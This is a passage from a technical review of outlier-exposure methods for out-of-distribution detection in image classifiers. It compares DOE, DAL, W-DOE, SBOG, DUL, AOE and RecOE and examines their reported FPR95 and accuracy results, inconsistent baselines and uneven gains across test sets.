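The shifted textures are harder to detect than the originals but remain clearly separate from cats. The shifted dogs have exactly the same values as cats, so a last layer that receives only this feature must become less confident on every cat. Training the whole network could help if the network learned another feature that separates dogs from cats.

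This kind of overlap occurs in real networks. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 and used dogs as outliers. Training had not required the network to separate cats from dogs, so their features overlapped heavily, and a detector based on distance in feature space had an AUROC of only 53.7%.

Li and colleagues found that ImageNet classifiers were about as confident on the "striped" images in the Textures collection as on ImageNet itself. These images are valid outliers, and their loss is high before any search begins. A high loss therefore doesn't reliably indicate that an outlier is invalid, and a rule like ATOM's, which skips the hardest outliers, may discard some of the most useful ones.

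### What a distance penalty measures

DAL and W-DOE both penalise movement in feature space, but they measure it from the auxiliary outliers. In the example, the textures and the dogs each move by 1 and incur the same penalty, although only the dogs' move is harmful. A limit strict enough to keep the dogs' features away from the cats' would also prevent useful changes to the textures.

The penalty still helps when all the auxiliary outliers start far from the in-distribution data, because a short move can't reach it. But even a small move may turn the outliers that most resemble that data into in-distribution examples.

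A more direct safeguard would be to check whether each searched outlier belongs to a class. This is circular, because a perfect check would itself be a perfect detector, but a check during training can be much slower than a detector in use. People or a larger model could inspect a sample of the searched outliers, but only if the method produces images, which DOE, DAL and W-DOE do not.

### Sinkhorn Boundary Outlier Generation

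*Beyond Empirical Support* (Sun and Liu, 2026) describes Sinkhorn Boundary Outlier Generation (SBOG), a method that produces images and constrains their meaning. An encoder turns each training image into a vector, and training aligns that vector with a fixed vector for the image's class, called the class anchor. SBOG then looks for vectors that the training data support only weakly.

It measures weak support with an energy. For a candidate $z$ and training vectors $z_1, \dots, z_n$,

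$$E(z) = -\varepsilon \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-d(z,z_i)/\varepsilon}\right)$$

Here $d$ is a distance, and $\varepsilon$ controls how quickly the influence of a training vector fades with distance. With two training vectors and $\varepsilon = 1$, a candidate at distances 1 and 3 from them has an energy of 1.57, while one at distances 2 and 2 has an energy of 2. The average distance is the same, but the first candidate has a close neighbour and therefore more support.

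The method works as follows:

1. Compute the energy of every training vector and keep those with the highest energies as starting points.
2. Pick a starting point at random and add random noise to it many times, which gives a set of candidates.
3. Keep the candidates whose energy is above a threshold and whose cosine similarity to the class anchor of the starting point is above a minimum.
4. Choose the remaining candidate with the highest energy, or return to step 2 if none remains.
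5. Turn the chosen vector into an image with a generative model, Stable Diffusion in the image experiments.

The similarity test keeps a candidate from drifting into another class. For example, a candidate that starts from a cat should not end up as a lion if lions are also a known class. Sun and Liu found that this test raised the share of candidates matching their intended class from 38.1% to 82.4%.

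However, the test sets a minimum similarity, so it keeps candidates close to their original class and does not check that they have left it. Only the energy threshold pushes them away, and a candidate can have weak support without being an outlier. A cat of a rare breed, photographed from an odd angle, could have a high energy and still be a cat. The starting points are real members of their classes, and a match with the intended class could even suggest that a candidate is not a valid outlier.

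Sun and Liu also ran a test where the right answer was known. They simulated time series from three processes, altered the processes in known ways, and used exact likelihood ratios to define a narrow target region just outside normal behaviour. SBOG placed 62.9% of its outliers in this region, compared with 30.5% for the best alternative, but more than a third still missed the target. SBOG's coverage of the least-covered part of the region was only 1.2%, about the same as the 1.1% for random generation.

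On real images, Sun and Liu judged the generated outliers by how well a detector trained on them performed. With 100 ImageNet classes as in-distribution data, average FPR95 was 15.33%, compared with 38.76% for Dream-OOD, an earlier method that also generates images. On CIFAR-100 the average was 12.44%, but results ranged from 0.10% on iSUN to 47.48% on Places365. Sun and Liu describe detection results as only indirect evidence of the generated outliers' quality. A detector can improve even if some of its training outliers are invalid.

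The method is mathematically linked to distributionally robust optimization (DRO) because its energy is one term in the dual formula for a worst case over a Sinkhorn ball, a smoothed variant of the Wasserstein ball. Sun and Liu use this link to justify their choice of candidates, but explicitly do not claim that the algorithm solves a DRO problem for a particular task. Generation does not use the detector's loss, so the method is not min-max training and does not directly push candidates towards confident predictions.

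One variant uses a robust loss to train the encoder. It lowered average FPR95 from 15.33% to 14.75% on ImageNet but raised it from 12.44% to 12.97% on CIFAR-100, so the results do not support Sun and Liu's description of the benefit as small but consistent. Their image comparisons do not include DOE, DAL or W-DOE.

### In-distribution images among the auxiliary outliers

Outliers can also be invalid before any search begins. Wang and colleagues tested this in the W-DOE paper by mixing in-distribution data into the auxiliary set, at shares from 10% to 50%. They compared W-DOE with ordinary outlier exposure and with WOODS, a method designed for contaminated data, using MaxLogit for all three. The table gives FPR95 with the paper's dataset labels.

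| In-distribution share | Outlier exposure, "CIFAR-10" | WOODS | W-DOE | Outlier exposure, "CIFAR-100" | WOODS | W-DOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40.51% | 36.57% | 30.82% | 9.13% | 6.74% | 6.03% |
| 20% | 43.22% | 36.54% | 34.82% | 9.52% | 6.87% | 6.56% |
| 30% | 47.58% | 37.65% | 42.16% | 9.48% | 7.43% | 9.17% |
| 40% | 50.71% | 43.10% | 51.81% | 11.35% | 7.91% | 10.23% |
| 50% | 56.51% | 47.85% | 60.87% | 14.73% | 8.31% | 14.00% |

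The two labels are almost certainly swapped. With clean auxiliary data, the same paper gives outlier exposure an average FPR95 of 6.02% on CIFAR-10 and 35.17% on CIFAR-100. If the labels were right, adding 10% in-distribution images would raise FPR95 almost sevenfold on CIFAR-10 and cut it almost fourfold on CIFAR-100. With the labels swapped, FPR95 rises from 6.02% to 9.13% on CIFAR-10 and from 35.17% to 40.51% on CIFAR-100, as one would expect from contamination. The W-DOE and AUROC figures also fit the swap.

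Wang and colleagues write that W-DOE still beats outlier exposure as the in-distribution share grows. This holds throughout only one of the two blocks of results, whichever data set each block represents. In the other block, which is probably CIFAR-100, W-DOE leads outlier exposure by 9.7 percentage points at 10% contamination but trails it by 1.1 at 40% and 4.4 at 50%. WOODS does better than W-DOE on both data sets at 30% contamination and above.

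Contamination need not ruin detection in principle. Suppose a share $\pi$ of the auxiliary set comes from the in-distribution data and every image has one clear class. The best prediction for an in-distribution image, from the earlier formula for combining the two losses, then gives its correct class a probability of

$$p_y^* = \frac{1 + \lambda\pi/K}{1 + \lambda\pi}$$

With ten classes and $\lambda = 1$, this is 0.92 at 10% contamination and 0.70 at 50%. The best prediction on a true outlier still gives each class 0.10, so a flexible network with unlimited data could separate the two groups perfectly. Real networks have limited flexibility and limited data, and they have to learn from conflicting examples.

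Contamination may harm W-DOE more because its search gives extra influence to confident predictions. Suppose its regret estimate gives each in-distribution image four times the influence of a true outlier. At 10% contamination, these images would have 31% of the influence on the search direction, and at 50% they would have 80%. The search would then mostly favor weight changes that make the network more confident about its own classes. This would explain why W-DOE goes from leading to trailing, although the experiment does not test this explanation.

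### Accuracy on altered images

Training a network to be unsure can harm classification even if every auxiliary outlier is valid. The harm may appear on images of known classes whose appearance has changed, for example because of noise or a different style, even if it doesn't appear on ordinary test images. The changed images still have a correct label, so they are not outliers, but the network may treat them as outliers.

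On images of this kind, Li and colleagues measured an accuracy loss of more than 10% with outlier exposure. They attribute the loss to the network learning to make low-confidence predictions on a large and varied set of inputs. They tested ordinary outlier exposure, not a min-max method.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, call this conflict the sensitive-robust dilemma. They prove a lower bound on the cross-entropy loss on altered images, $R_{\text{shift}}$. In the notation used here, it implies

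$$R_{\text{shift}}(\theta) \ge C - \sqrt{2\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{real}}}\big[\ell_{\text{OE}}(\theta; x) - \log K\big]} - 2d$$

The constant $C$ depends on the data and the type of network. The last term contains $d$, which measures how differently networks of that type can behave on altered images and on outliers. If training reduces the gap between the expected outlier loss and its minimum from 0.50 to 0.02, the square root falls from 1 to 0.2 and the lower bound rises by 0.8.

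The bound matters only if $d$ is small. Zhang and colleagues argue that it is, because outliers are very diverse and some closely resemble familiar images, but resemblance in some cases is not enough. If only a tenth of the outliers resemble altered images, a flexible class of networks can include two that disagree completely on every altered image but on only that tenth of the outliers, so $d$ is still about 0.9. The bound also concerns cross-entropy loss, which can rise without changing accuracy if the correct class still ranks first.

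The experiments are stronger evidence. Zhang and colleagues added random noise to test images and measured both accuracy and detection. The table compares ordinary training, outlier exposure (which they call entropy regularization), POEM, and their own remedy, Decoupled Uncertainty Learning (DUL).

| Training | CIFAR-10: accuracy with noise | FPR95 | CIFAR-100: accuracy with noise | FPR95 | ImageNet-200: accuracy with noise | FPR95 |
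|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 87.35% | 41.96% | 55.95% | 74.63% | 74.84% | 58.23% |
| Outlier exposure | 72.57% | 6.63% | 45.48% | 22.29% | 74.75% | 53.62% |
| POEM | 78.89% | 3.32% | 42.18% | 9.89% | | |
| DUL | 88.01% | 5.89% | 56.27% | 12.49% | 75.59% | 49.14% |

On CIFAR-10, outlier exposure lowered accuracy by 14.8 percentage points on noisy images but by less than 0.1 on clean ones, so reporting only clean accuracy could hide the problem. The accuracy loss also depends on the data. It was 6.8 points on CIFAR-10 with a different auxiliary set, TIN-597, and almost zero on ImageNet-200, where detection also improved only slightly.

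The weight of the outlier loss matters too. In a separate set of runs on CIFAR-10, a weight of 0.0005 reduced FPR95 from 35.15% to 8.36% and raised the error on noisy images from 9.55% to 13.58%. A weight of 0.5 reduced FPR95 only a little further, to 5.60%, but raised the error to 18.53%. The smallest weight thus gave about 90% of the detection gain for less than half the cost. (These error rates don't match the main table, although the paper describes the settings as the same, so they are best compared with one another.)

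### Separating two kinds of uncertainty

DUL avoids training towards an even split. Its network predicts a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible class probabilities with one positive parameter per class. With two classes, parameters of 20 and 5 give the first class an average probability of 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.08. Parameters of 4 and 1 give the same average but a standard deviation of 0.16, so the network makes the same prediction with less certainty.

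Training starts from an ordinary classifier and increases this second kind of uncertainty on auxiliary outliers, while penalising any change in their average class probabilities. The detector uses the spread to flag outliers, and the classifier still uses the average. In the experiments, DUL kept or slightly improved accuracy on noisy images and detected outliers well, although POEM had a lower FPR95 on both CIFAR data sets.

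DUL might also make invalid outliers less harmful. If a searched outlier is actually a cat, training the classifier towards an even split across classes makes it less confident that the image is a cat. DUL would mostly preserve the class prediction, though the detector could still learn to reject the image. Zhang and colleagues did not include DOE, DAL or W-DOE in their main comparison, so that comparison does not test whether DUL works with a worst-case search.

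### A softer target

AOE, the method of Wan and colleagues, also avoids the even split. It softens the network's own prediction by dividing the logits by a temperature $T$ before applying softmax, and trains towards the result:

$$q_T(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(f(x)/T\big)$$

With logits of 4 and 0, the first class has a probability of 0.98. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 4 lowers it to 0.73, and this softened prediction is the network's target. The network learns to be less confident but still ranks the classes in the same order. Training adjusts the temperature together with the weights and keeps it between 1 and 10. One part of the loss pulls the softened prediction towards an even split between the classes, and another pulls the network's prediction towards the softened one. The detector does not use the temperature after training.

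Wan and colleagues attribute the benefit to preserving relations between classes, but one of their comparisons casts some doubt on this. On CIFAR-100 with clearly different outliers, FPR95 was 54.82% with outlier exposure, 46.12% with AOE and 50.19% with a variant called Random-Soft. If that variant uses random soft targets, as its name suggests, the targets carry no information about class relations, yet it still achieves about half of AOE's gain. Its results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 4.28 points.

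Unlike Li and Zhang and their colleagues, Wan and colleagues tested min-max methods. On each data set, they trained all the methods with the same network and auxiliary outliers, and measured accuracy on ordinary images of the known classes.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 95.06% | 77.25% | 86.37% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.63% | 76.84% | 85.78% |
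| DOE | 94.32% | 75.69% | 79.87% |
| DAL | 92.95% | 75.60% | 86.18% |
| AOE | 94.79% | 76.90% | 86.49% |

DOE and DAL were less accurate than outlier exposure in five of the six comparisons. Most of the differences are small, but on ImageNet-200 DOE was 6.5 points less accurate than training without outliers. Its accuracy there also varied much more between runs, with a standard deviation of 3.12 points. Invalid outliers could cause such losses, but so could unstable training or badly chosen settings.

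Adding AOE to either DOE or DAL lowered FPR95 by about 1 to 6 points on all three data sets, both for outliers similar to the known classes and for clearly different ones. This suggests that a worst-case search doesn't require an even-split target and can work better with a gentler one.

Wan and colleagues did not report accuracy on altered images of known classes, where outlier exposure did the most damage in the other two studies. Min-max training could increase that damage by pushing the region of uncertainty closer to the known classes, where altered images are likely to lie. It could also reduce the damage, since training with small weight changes may make the features more stable.

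## How large and how even the gains are

Min-max training can lower classification accuracy, so its value depends on how much it improves detection. Most of the published gains over ordinary outlier exposure are large. The table gives averages over the usual test sets, five for CIFAR and four for ImageNet.

| Method and data | FPR95, outlier exposure | FPR95, method | AUROC, outlier exposure | AUROC, method |
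|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOE, CIFAR-10 | 12.41% | 5.15% | 97.85% | 98.78% |
| DOE, CIFAR-100 | 45.68% | 25.38% | 87.61% | 93.97% |
| DOE, ImageNet | 73.80% | 59.83% | 78.90% | 83.54% |
| DAL, CIFAR-10 | 4.67% | 2.68% | 98.88% | 99.01% |
| DAL, CIFAR-100 | 43.14% | 29.68% | 90.27% | 93.92% |

Wang and colleagues report that W-DOE lowered average FPR95 by 8.33 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 20.27 on CIFAR-100 and 24.55 on ImageNet. All three methods start from a Wide ResNet-40-2 for CIFAR, but DAL trains with different auxiliary outliers, so the table doesn't show whether DAL or DOE is the better method.

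DOE also improves detection when the network is trained from scratch. In Wang and colleagues' 150-epoch runs, FPR95 fell from 15.46% to 5.85% on CIFAR-10 and from 46.02% to 26.47% on CIFAR-100. In the main experiments, DOE's accuracy on the known classes was 0.4 points lower than outlier exposure's on CIFAR-10, 0.8 points lower on CIFAR-100, and the same on ImageNet. Wan and colleagues found a much larger drop in accuracy on ImageNet-200.

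### Harder outliers and X-rays

Many of the usual test outliers look quite unlike CIFAR images. The DOE and DAL papers therefore also test CIFAR-10 classifiers on outliers from LSUN-Fix (scenes), ImageNet-Resize and CIFAR-100, which resemble CIFAR-10 in style. The table gives FPR95, with the auxiliary set in brackets.

| Test outliers | Outlier exposure (Tiny-ImageNet) | DOE (Tiny-ImageNet) | Outlier exposure (80 Million) | DOE (80 Million) | DAL (80 Million) |
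|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN-Fix | 10.45% | 3.00% | 1.75% | 1.97% | 1.39% |
| ImageNet-Resize | 14.95% | 7.20% | 6.76% | 5.98% | 5.60% |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.55% | 41.55% | 29.40% | 29.75% | 25.45% |

With Tiny-ImageNet, DOE helped on all three sets, but with 80 Million Tiny Images it was slightly worse than outlier exposure on two of them. DAL improved on outlier exposure each time, by 0.4 to 4 points. POEM did slightly better than DAL on LSUN-Fix, at 1.24%, although Wang and colleagues write that DAL beats the other methods across these sets.

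On CIFAR-100, changing the auxiliary set improved ordinary outlier exposure by 24 points, twice as much as DOE did. CIFAR-100's images come from 80 Million Tiny Images, so the auxiliary and test outliers share a source in this test.

Wang and colleagues chose Oxford-Pets, ImageNet-Fix and ImageNet-Resize as the hard sets for testing W-DOE. W-DOE did best overall, and its advantage was clearest when CIFAR-100 was the in-distribution set.

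W-DOE was also tested on chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection. In one test, the classifier learned to recognise enlarged hearts and collapsed lungs, and the outliers were fractures. In the other, it learned to recognise lung opacity and fluid around the lungs, and the outliers were fractures and pneumonia. The remaining classes in the collection supplied the auxiliary outliers. W-DOE performed better than the other methods, but most of the methods performed relatively poorly. Since the auxiliary and test outliers came from the same collection, they were probably closer to each other than in the photograph tests. Something other than this distance may limit detection here, perhaps that a fracture changes only a small part of an X-ray.

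### How much comes from the score

DOE's main comparison uses MSP to score outlier exposure but MaxLogit to score DOE. Wang and colleagues argue that the score is not the main reason for the improvement, and they support this in an appendix by testing both training methods with both scores. The table gives FPR95.

| Data | Outlier exposure, MSP | Outlier exposure, MaxLogit | DOE, MSP | DOE, MaxLogit |
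|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12.41% | 11.07% | 7.83% | 5.15% |
| CIFAR-100 | 45.68% | 35.95% | 30.50% | 25.38% |
| ImageNet | 73.80% | 71.25% | 65.20% | 59.83% |

DOE does better with either score, so the training itself helps. But when both methods use MaxLogit, its gain on CIFAR-100 is 10.6 points, about half of the 20.3 in the main comparison. The gain also falls on CIFAR-10, from 7.3 to 5.9 points, and on ImageNet, from 14.0 to 11.4.

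How much of the gain comes from changing the score depends on whether the score or the training method is changed first. On CIFAR-100, switching from MSP to MaxLogit lowers FPR95 by 9.7 points (48% of the total gain) with outlier exposure, but by only 5.1 points (25%) after DOE training.

### How much comes from random weight changes

DOE's search is only useful if it finds better weight changes than chance would. Wang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 by replacing the searched changes with fixed or random ones:

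| Weight change during outlier training | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None (outlier exposure, MSP) | 45.68% | 87.61% |
| All ones | 38.30% | 92.67% |
| Gaussian noise | 32.78% | 91.25% |
| Uniform noise | 32.50% | 91.55% |
| Searched (DOE, MaxLogit) | 25.38% | 93.97% |

Random noise achieves about 13 of DOE's 20 points, but it's unclear how much of this comes from the noise itself, because the paper doesn't specify the score for the three middle rows. The breakdown is very different for the two possible scores:

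| Source of the gain | If the noise result uses MaxLogit | If it uses MSP |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 9.7 points (48%) | 5.1 points (25%) |
| Uniform noise | 3.5 points (17%) | 13.2 points (65%) |
| Search | 7.1 points (35%) | 2.0 points (10%) |

The middle column first switches outlier exposure to MaxLogit (45.68% to 35.95%), then adds noise (32.50%), then replaces the noise with the search (25.38%). The last column first adds the noise (32.50%), then the search with MSP (30.50%), and finally changes the score.

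The search therefore contributes between a tenth and a third of the gain. Each estimate relies on a single result, and a difference of 2 points could easily be due to chance.

The comparison may also be unfair to random noise. DOE limits the length of its weight change to 1, while the formulas for the random versions have no such limit. In a layer with 10,000 weights, Gaussian noise has a length of about 100. Unless the experiments rescaled it, the noise was much larger than DOE's changes, and smaller noise might have worked better.

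DOE's other settings are unlikely to explain much of the gain. In the run described earlier where all ten epochs were warm-up, FPR95 was 35.33%, almost the same as for outlier exposure with MaxLogit. The settings also don't seem to have been tuned to the test outliers, since every smoothing value tested from 0.1 to 0.5 gave a slightly better FPR95 (23.12% to 24.79%) than the standard $\beta = 0.6$ (25.11%).

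### Repeated runs

The most careful comparison is in the W-DOE paper, where Wang and colleagues ran each method with five random seeds and used MaxLogit throughout. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of FPR95, followed by mean AUROC.

| Training | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | AUROC | CIFAR-100, FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 6.02 ± 0.13% | 98.49% | 35.17 ± 0.25% | 93.14% |
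| DOE | 5.60 ± 0.28% | 98.68% | 26.48 ± 0.98% | 93.74% |
| W-DOE | 4.77 ± 0.24% | 98.82% | 23.55 ± 0.94% | 94.37% |

On CIFAR-100, W-DOE improves on outlier exposure by 11.6 points, far more than the variation between runs. DOE provides 8.7 of those points, and W-DOE adds the other 2.9. The worst W-DOE run (24.86%) was slightly better than the best DOE run (25.11%). Some of W-DOE's advantage may come from longer training rather than its penalty on feature movement, because its standard training on CIFAR lasts 15 epochs instead of 10.

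On CIFAR-10, DOE improves on outlier exposure by only 0.4 points. The two methods' results overlap across runs, although DOE did better with every seed.

AUROC improves much less than FPR95. On CIFAR-100, W-DOE reduces FPR95 by a third, but the chance that a random outlier scores higher than a random in-distribution image falls by less than a fifth, from 6.9% to 5.6%. Much of the gain is therefore near the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution data, and a system that uses a different threshold might benefit less.

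W-DOE's gain on CIFAR-10 is 1.25 points in this comparison and 8.33 in the headline comparison. If W-DOE performed about equally well in both, outlier exposure had an FPR95 of about 6% in this comparison and 13% in the headline one. The headline comparison probably uses MSP to score outlier exposure, but switching to MaxLogit improved the result by only 1.3 points in the DOE paper.

The test sets also differ slightly, because the W-DOE paper includes both cropped and resized versions of LSUN, making six sets instead of five. The extra set doesn't fully explain why outlier exposure with MaxLogit had an FPR95 of 11.07% in the DOE paper and 6.02% in the W-DOE paper. Even if the detector caught every image in that set, the average would fall only to 9.2%. The outlier exposure baseline was probably better trained in the later paper.

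The DOE paper also reports five repeated runs, whose results don't match its main table. On CIFAR-100, they average 29.3% across the test sets, compared with 25.38% in the main table. On house numbers (SVHN), they average 28.47%, with a standard deviation of 0.35 points, compared with 19.20% in the main table. A difference that large is very unlikely to be chance, so the settings or starting network probably differed. The repeated runs still show a gain of 15.6 points over outlier exposure, though this may again include a change of score.

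### What contributes to DAL's gain

DAL uses MSP as its scoring function, as outlier exposure usually does, so its gain does not come from a better score. Longer training accounts for 5.8 of the 13.5 points on CIFAR-100, where outlier exposure reached 37.35% when trained for DAL's 50 epochs. The remaining 7.7 points are a fairer estimate of what DAL's search and its settings add.

Wang and colleagues compared DAL with several other methods that use auxiliary outliers. The table gives FPR95 on CIFAR-100.

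| Training | SVHN | LSUN | iSUN | Textures | Places365 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 46.73% | 16.30% | 47.97% | 50.39% | 54.30% | 43.14% |
| DOE | 43.10% | 13.95% | 47.25% | 49.40% | 51.05% | 40.95% |
| Energy fine-tuning | 35.34% | 16.27% | 33.21% | 46.13% | 50.45% | 36.28% |
| POEM | 22.27% | 13.66% | 42.46% | 45.94% | 49.50% | 34.77% |
| DAL | 19.35% | 16.05% | 26.05% | 37.60% | 49.35% | 29.68% |

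Energy fine-tuning achieves about half of DAL's gain by changing the loss and the score, without a worst-case search. Most of DAL's advantage over POEM is on iSUN and Textures.

Wang and colleagues also report that DAL takes half as long per epoch as DOE, because it searches over features rather than the weights of the whole network. But DAL's standard schedule on CIFAR has five times as many epochs.

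### How much depends on the auxiliary set

DOE's gain over outlier exposure almost disappears in the DAL paper. On CIFAR-100 with Tiny-ImageNet, DOE reduced FPR95 from outlier exposure's 45.68% to 25.38%, a gain of 20.3 points. With 80 Million Tiny Images, the reduction was only 2.2 points, from 43.14% to 40.95%. Outlier exposure performed about equally well with the two sets, while DOE performed much worse with the second.

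A different score can't explain this, because DOE still reached 30.50% with Tiny-ImageNet when it used MSP. Part of the reason may be near-duplicates of in-distribution images, which Chen and colleagues blamed when training on the hardest outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images worked badly for CIFAR-100. But DAL also searches for a worst case, and it did well with the same images. DOE's settings may have suited Tiny-ImageNet better, since Wang and colleagues ran each competing method with its suggested settings.

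On CIFAR-10, the choice of auxiliary set matters about as much as the training method. Outlier exposure, scored with MSP, had an FPR95 of 12.41% using Tiny-ImageNet and 4.67% using 80 Million Tiny Images. That difference of 7.7 points is close to DOE's main gain on CIFAR-10, which was 7.3 points. Collecting better example outliers may therefore help as much as a min-max search.

### How even the gains are

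The table below compares ordinary outlier exposure with min-max training on FPR95. It includes the gap between the worst and best test sets because the average can fall without detection becoming more even. The last column leaves out LSUN, the easiest CIFAR test set for outlier exposure in every row.

| Comparison | Average | Worst set | Gap | Gap without LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAL, CIFAR-10 | 4.7% → 2.7% | 12.0% → 7.7% | 10.8 → 6.9 | 9.6 → 6.9 |
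| DAL, CIFAR-100 | 43.1% → 29.7% | 54.3% → 49.4% | 38.0 → 33.3 | 7.6 → 30.0 |
| DOE, CIFAR-10 | 12.4% → 5.2% | 28.1% → 15.1% | 27.3 → 15.1 | 23.8 → 14.4 |
| DOE, CIFAR-100, main result | 45.7% → 25.4% | 65.9% → 58.0% | 54.2 → 53.9 | 18.5 → 45.2 |
| DOE, CIFAR-100, five runs | 45.0% → 29.3% | 65.1% → 50.7% | 52.8 → 45.4 | 20.7 → 28.4 |
| DOE, ImageNet | 73.8% → 59.8% | 80.1% → 80.9% | 13.7 → 46.3 | |

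Detection became more even on CIFAR-10, where the gap shrank by more than a third for DAL and almost half for DOE.

On CIFAR-100, DAL lowered average FPR95 by 13.5 points but improved the worst set, Places365, by only 5. House numbers and iSUN together account for 73% of the total improvement. The gap between the best and worst sets shrank a little only because LSUN, which was already easy, hardly changed. On the other four sets, FPR95 was nearly even with outlier exposure, between 47% and 54%, but ranged from 19% to 49% with DAL.

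On Places365, the worst set, DAL also has almost no advantage over methods without its Wasserstein search. Its FPR95 was 49.35%, compared with 49.50% for POEM and 50.45% for energy fine-tuning. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, DAL and POEM both had an FPR95 of 7.65% on Places365.

For DOE on CIFAR-100, the gap hardly changed in the main result but shrank by 7.3 points in the repeated runs, where the worst set improved by 14.4 points, almost as much as the average. The repeated runs deserve more weight, but even there the gap widened once LSUN was left out.

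The gains are most clearly uneven on ImageNet. DOE lowered FPR95 from 78.31% to 55.87% on iNaturalist and from 66.38% to 34.67% on Textures. On Places365, FPR95 fell only from 70.41% to 67.84%, and on SUN, already the worst set, it rose slightly. Nearly all of the average gain came from two of the four sets, and the gap between the best and worst sets more than tripled.

These results don't directly contradict DOE's aim, because Wang and colleagues define uniform performance by the worst regret. If no network could detect SUN's scenes much better, DOE could have a high error on them and still have a low regret. Testing that explanation requires a detector that shows what error is achievable on the difficult sets.

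### A comparison with RecOE

A newer method, RecOE, provides such a detector. In *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026) train with auxiliary outliers but without a worst-case search. They find two low-dimensional subspaces of the network's features, one that fits in-distribution data well and one that fits the auxiliary outliers well.

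RecOE first scales an image's features to length 1. For each subspace $j$, it subtracts the average features of the matching training data, which gives $z_j$, and measures how much of $z_j$ lies outside the subspace:

$$E_j(x) = \lVert z_j - U_j U_j^\top z_j \rVert^2$$

The columns of $U_j$ are perpendicular directions that span the subspace. The detection score is

$$s(x) = E_{\text{aux}}(x) - E_{\text{in}}(x)$$

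Suppose there are two features, with the in-distribution subspace as the horizontal axis and the outlier subspace as the vertical axis. Ignoring the subtraction of averages, an image with features (0.6, 0.8) has an in-distribution error of $0.8^2 = 0.64$ and an outlier error of $0.6^2 = 0.36$. Its score is $0.36 - 0.64 = -0.28$, which suggests an outlier.

Training adjusts the network and both subspaces together. It lowers each group's error in its own subspace, raises its error in the other group's subspace, and penalises overlap between the two. The network also keeps learning to classify in-distribution data.

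On ImageNet, RecOE averaged an FPR95 of 36.32%, compared with 61.94% for outlier exposure. DivOE, the search by Zhu and colleagues that extrapolates from auxiliary outliers, lowered this only to 60.12%. Mahalanobis++, which scores the normalised features of an unchanged classifier and needs no example outliers, averaged 49.54%.

Shen and colleagues cite DOE for their experimental design but don't include DOE, DAL or W-DOE in the comparison. The table adds DOE's own published results, which use the same network type, auxiliary collection and four test collections.

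| Method | iNaturalist | SUN | Places365 | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis++ | 50.15% | 66.23% | 76.08% | 5.71% | 49.54% |
| DOE | 55.87% | 80.94% | 67.84% | 34.67% | 59.83% |
| RecOE | 7.85% | 30.67% | 51.69% | 55.08% | 36.32% |

DOE misses 81% of SUN's scenes, while RecOE misses 31%. Differences in experimental details could explain some of this 50-point gap, but probably not most of it, so DOE's miss rate on SUN appears to be far above what is achievable. However, regret in DOE is based on the outlier loss, not on FPR95.

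On ImageNet, RecOE's results were no more even than DOE's, with a gap of 47 points between the best and worst outlier sets, but its worst result was much better. On CIFAR-10, RecOE had both a lower worst case and a smaller gap than outlier exposure. Outlier exposure's FPR95 ranged from 0% on iSUN and resized LSUN to 44.86% on Places365, while RecOE's ranged from 0.62% to 11.32%. RecOE's average was 4.36%, compared with 13.76% for outlier exposure. RecOE doesn't use a min-max search, so detection can evidently become more even without one.

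Much of RecOE's gain comes from how it scores the features. When Shen and colleagues froze the entire ImageNet classifier and learned only the two subspaces, FPR95 was 46.78%, already 15 points lower than with outlier exposure. DOE, DAL and W-DOE, by contrast, use simple scores based on the network's outputs. A min-max search might work better with a score like RecOE's, but these experiments don't test that combination.

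RecOE also depends on its auxiliary outliers. Shen and colleagues ran a test with 100 ImageNet classes as in-distribution data and 800 others as auxiliary outliers. Compared with outlier exposure, RecOE reduced FPR95 only from 69.17% to 63.57%, and it worsened AUROC from 85.78% to 80.78%.

### Why the baselines differ

The same method can have very different results in different papers. The table gives average FPR95 on CIFAR-10.

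| Method | DAL paper | RecOE paper |
|---|---|---|
| No outliers, MSP | 50.15% | 52.21% |
| Outlier exposure | 4.67% | 13.76% |
| Energy fine-tuning | 3.46% | 18.15% |
| POEM | 2.81% | 17.81% |

The ordinary classifiers perform about equally well in the DAL and RecOE papers, but the ranking of the other methods reverses. POEM is better than outlier exposure in the DAL paper and worse in the RecOE paper. The most likely reason is the auxiliary set, which is 80 Million Tiny Images in DAL's comparison and Tiny-ImageNet in RecOE's. The test sets also differ slightly, because the RecOE paper replaces house numbers with a second version of LSUN.

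On ImageNet, the DOE and RecOE papers report different results for outlier exposure even with the same auxiliary collection. Without outlier training, MSP's FPR95 is 75.32% in the DOE paper and 75.23% in the RecOE paper. Outlier exposure lowers it to 73.80% in the DOE paper and 61.94% in the RecOE paper. This 12-point difference is nearly as large as DOE's gain over outlier exposure in its own paper, where DOE reaches 59.83%. Compared with the RecOE paper's 61.94%, that would be an improvement of only about 2 points.

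The reason is unclear. Both papers describe four epochs of training from a standard ResNet-50, but they report accuracies of 74.55% and 68.72% for the starting classifier, so the networks or test procedures may have differed. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski found in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable* that small variations in the architecture of the same network, such as ResNet-101, make detection results unstable.

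W-DOE's 24.55-point reduction in FPR95 from outlier exposure on ImageNet is equally sensitive to the baseline. If outlier exposure had the same FPR95 as in the DOE paper, W-DOE's would be about 49%, which is much better than DOE's, about the same as Mahalanobis++'s and 13 points worse than RecOE's.

Independent tests would help settle these differences, but most of the evidence on DOE, DAL and W-DOE comes from one group. Qizhou Wang and Bo Han co-wrote all three papers, so the DAL paper's rerun of DOE is not an outside replication. A university record lists two citations for the W-DOE paper but doesn't date the count.

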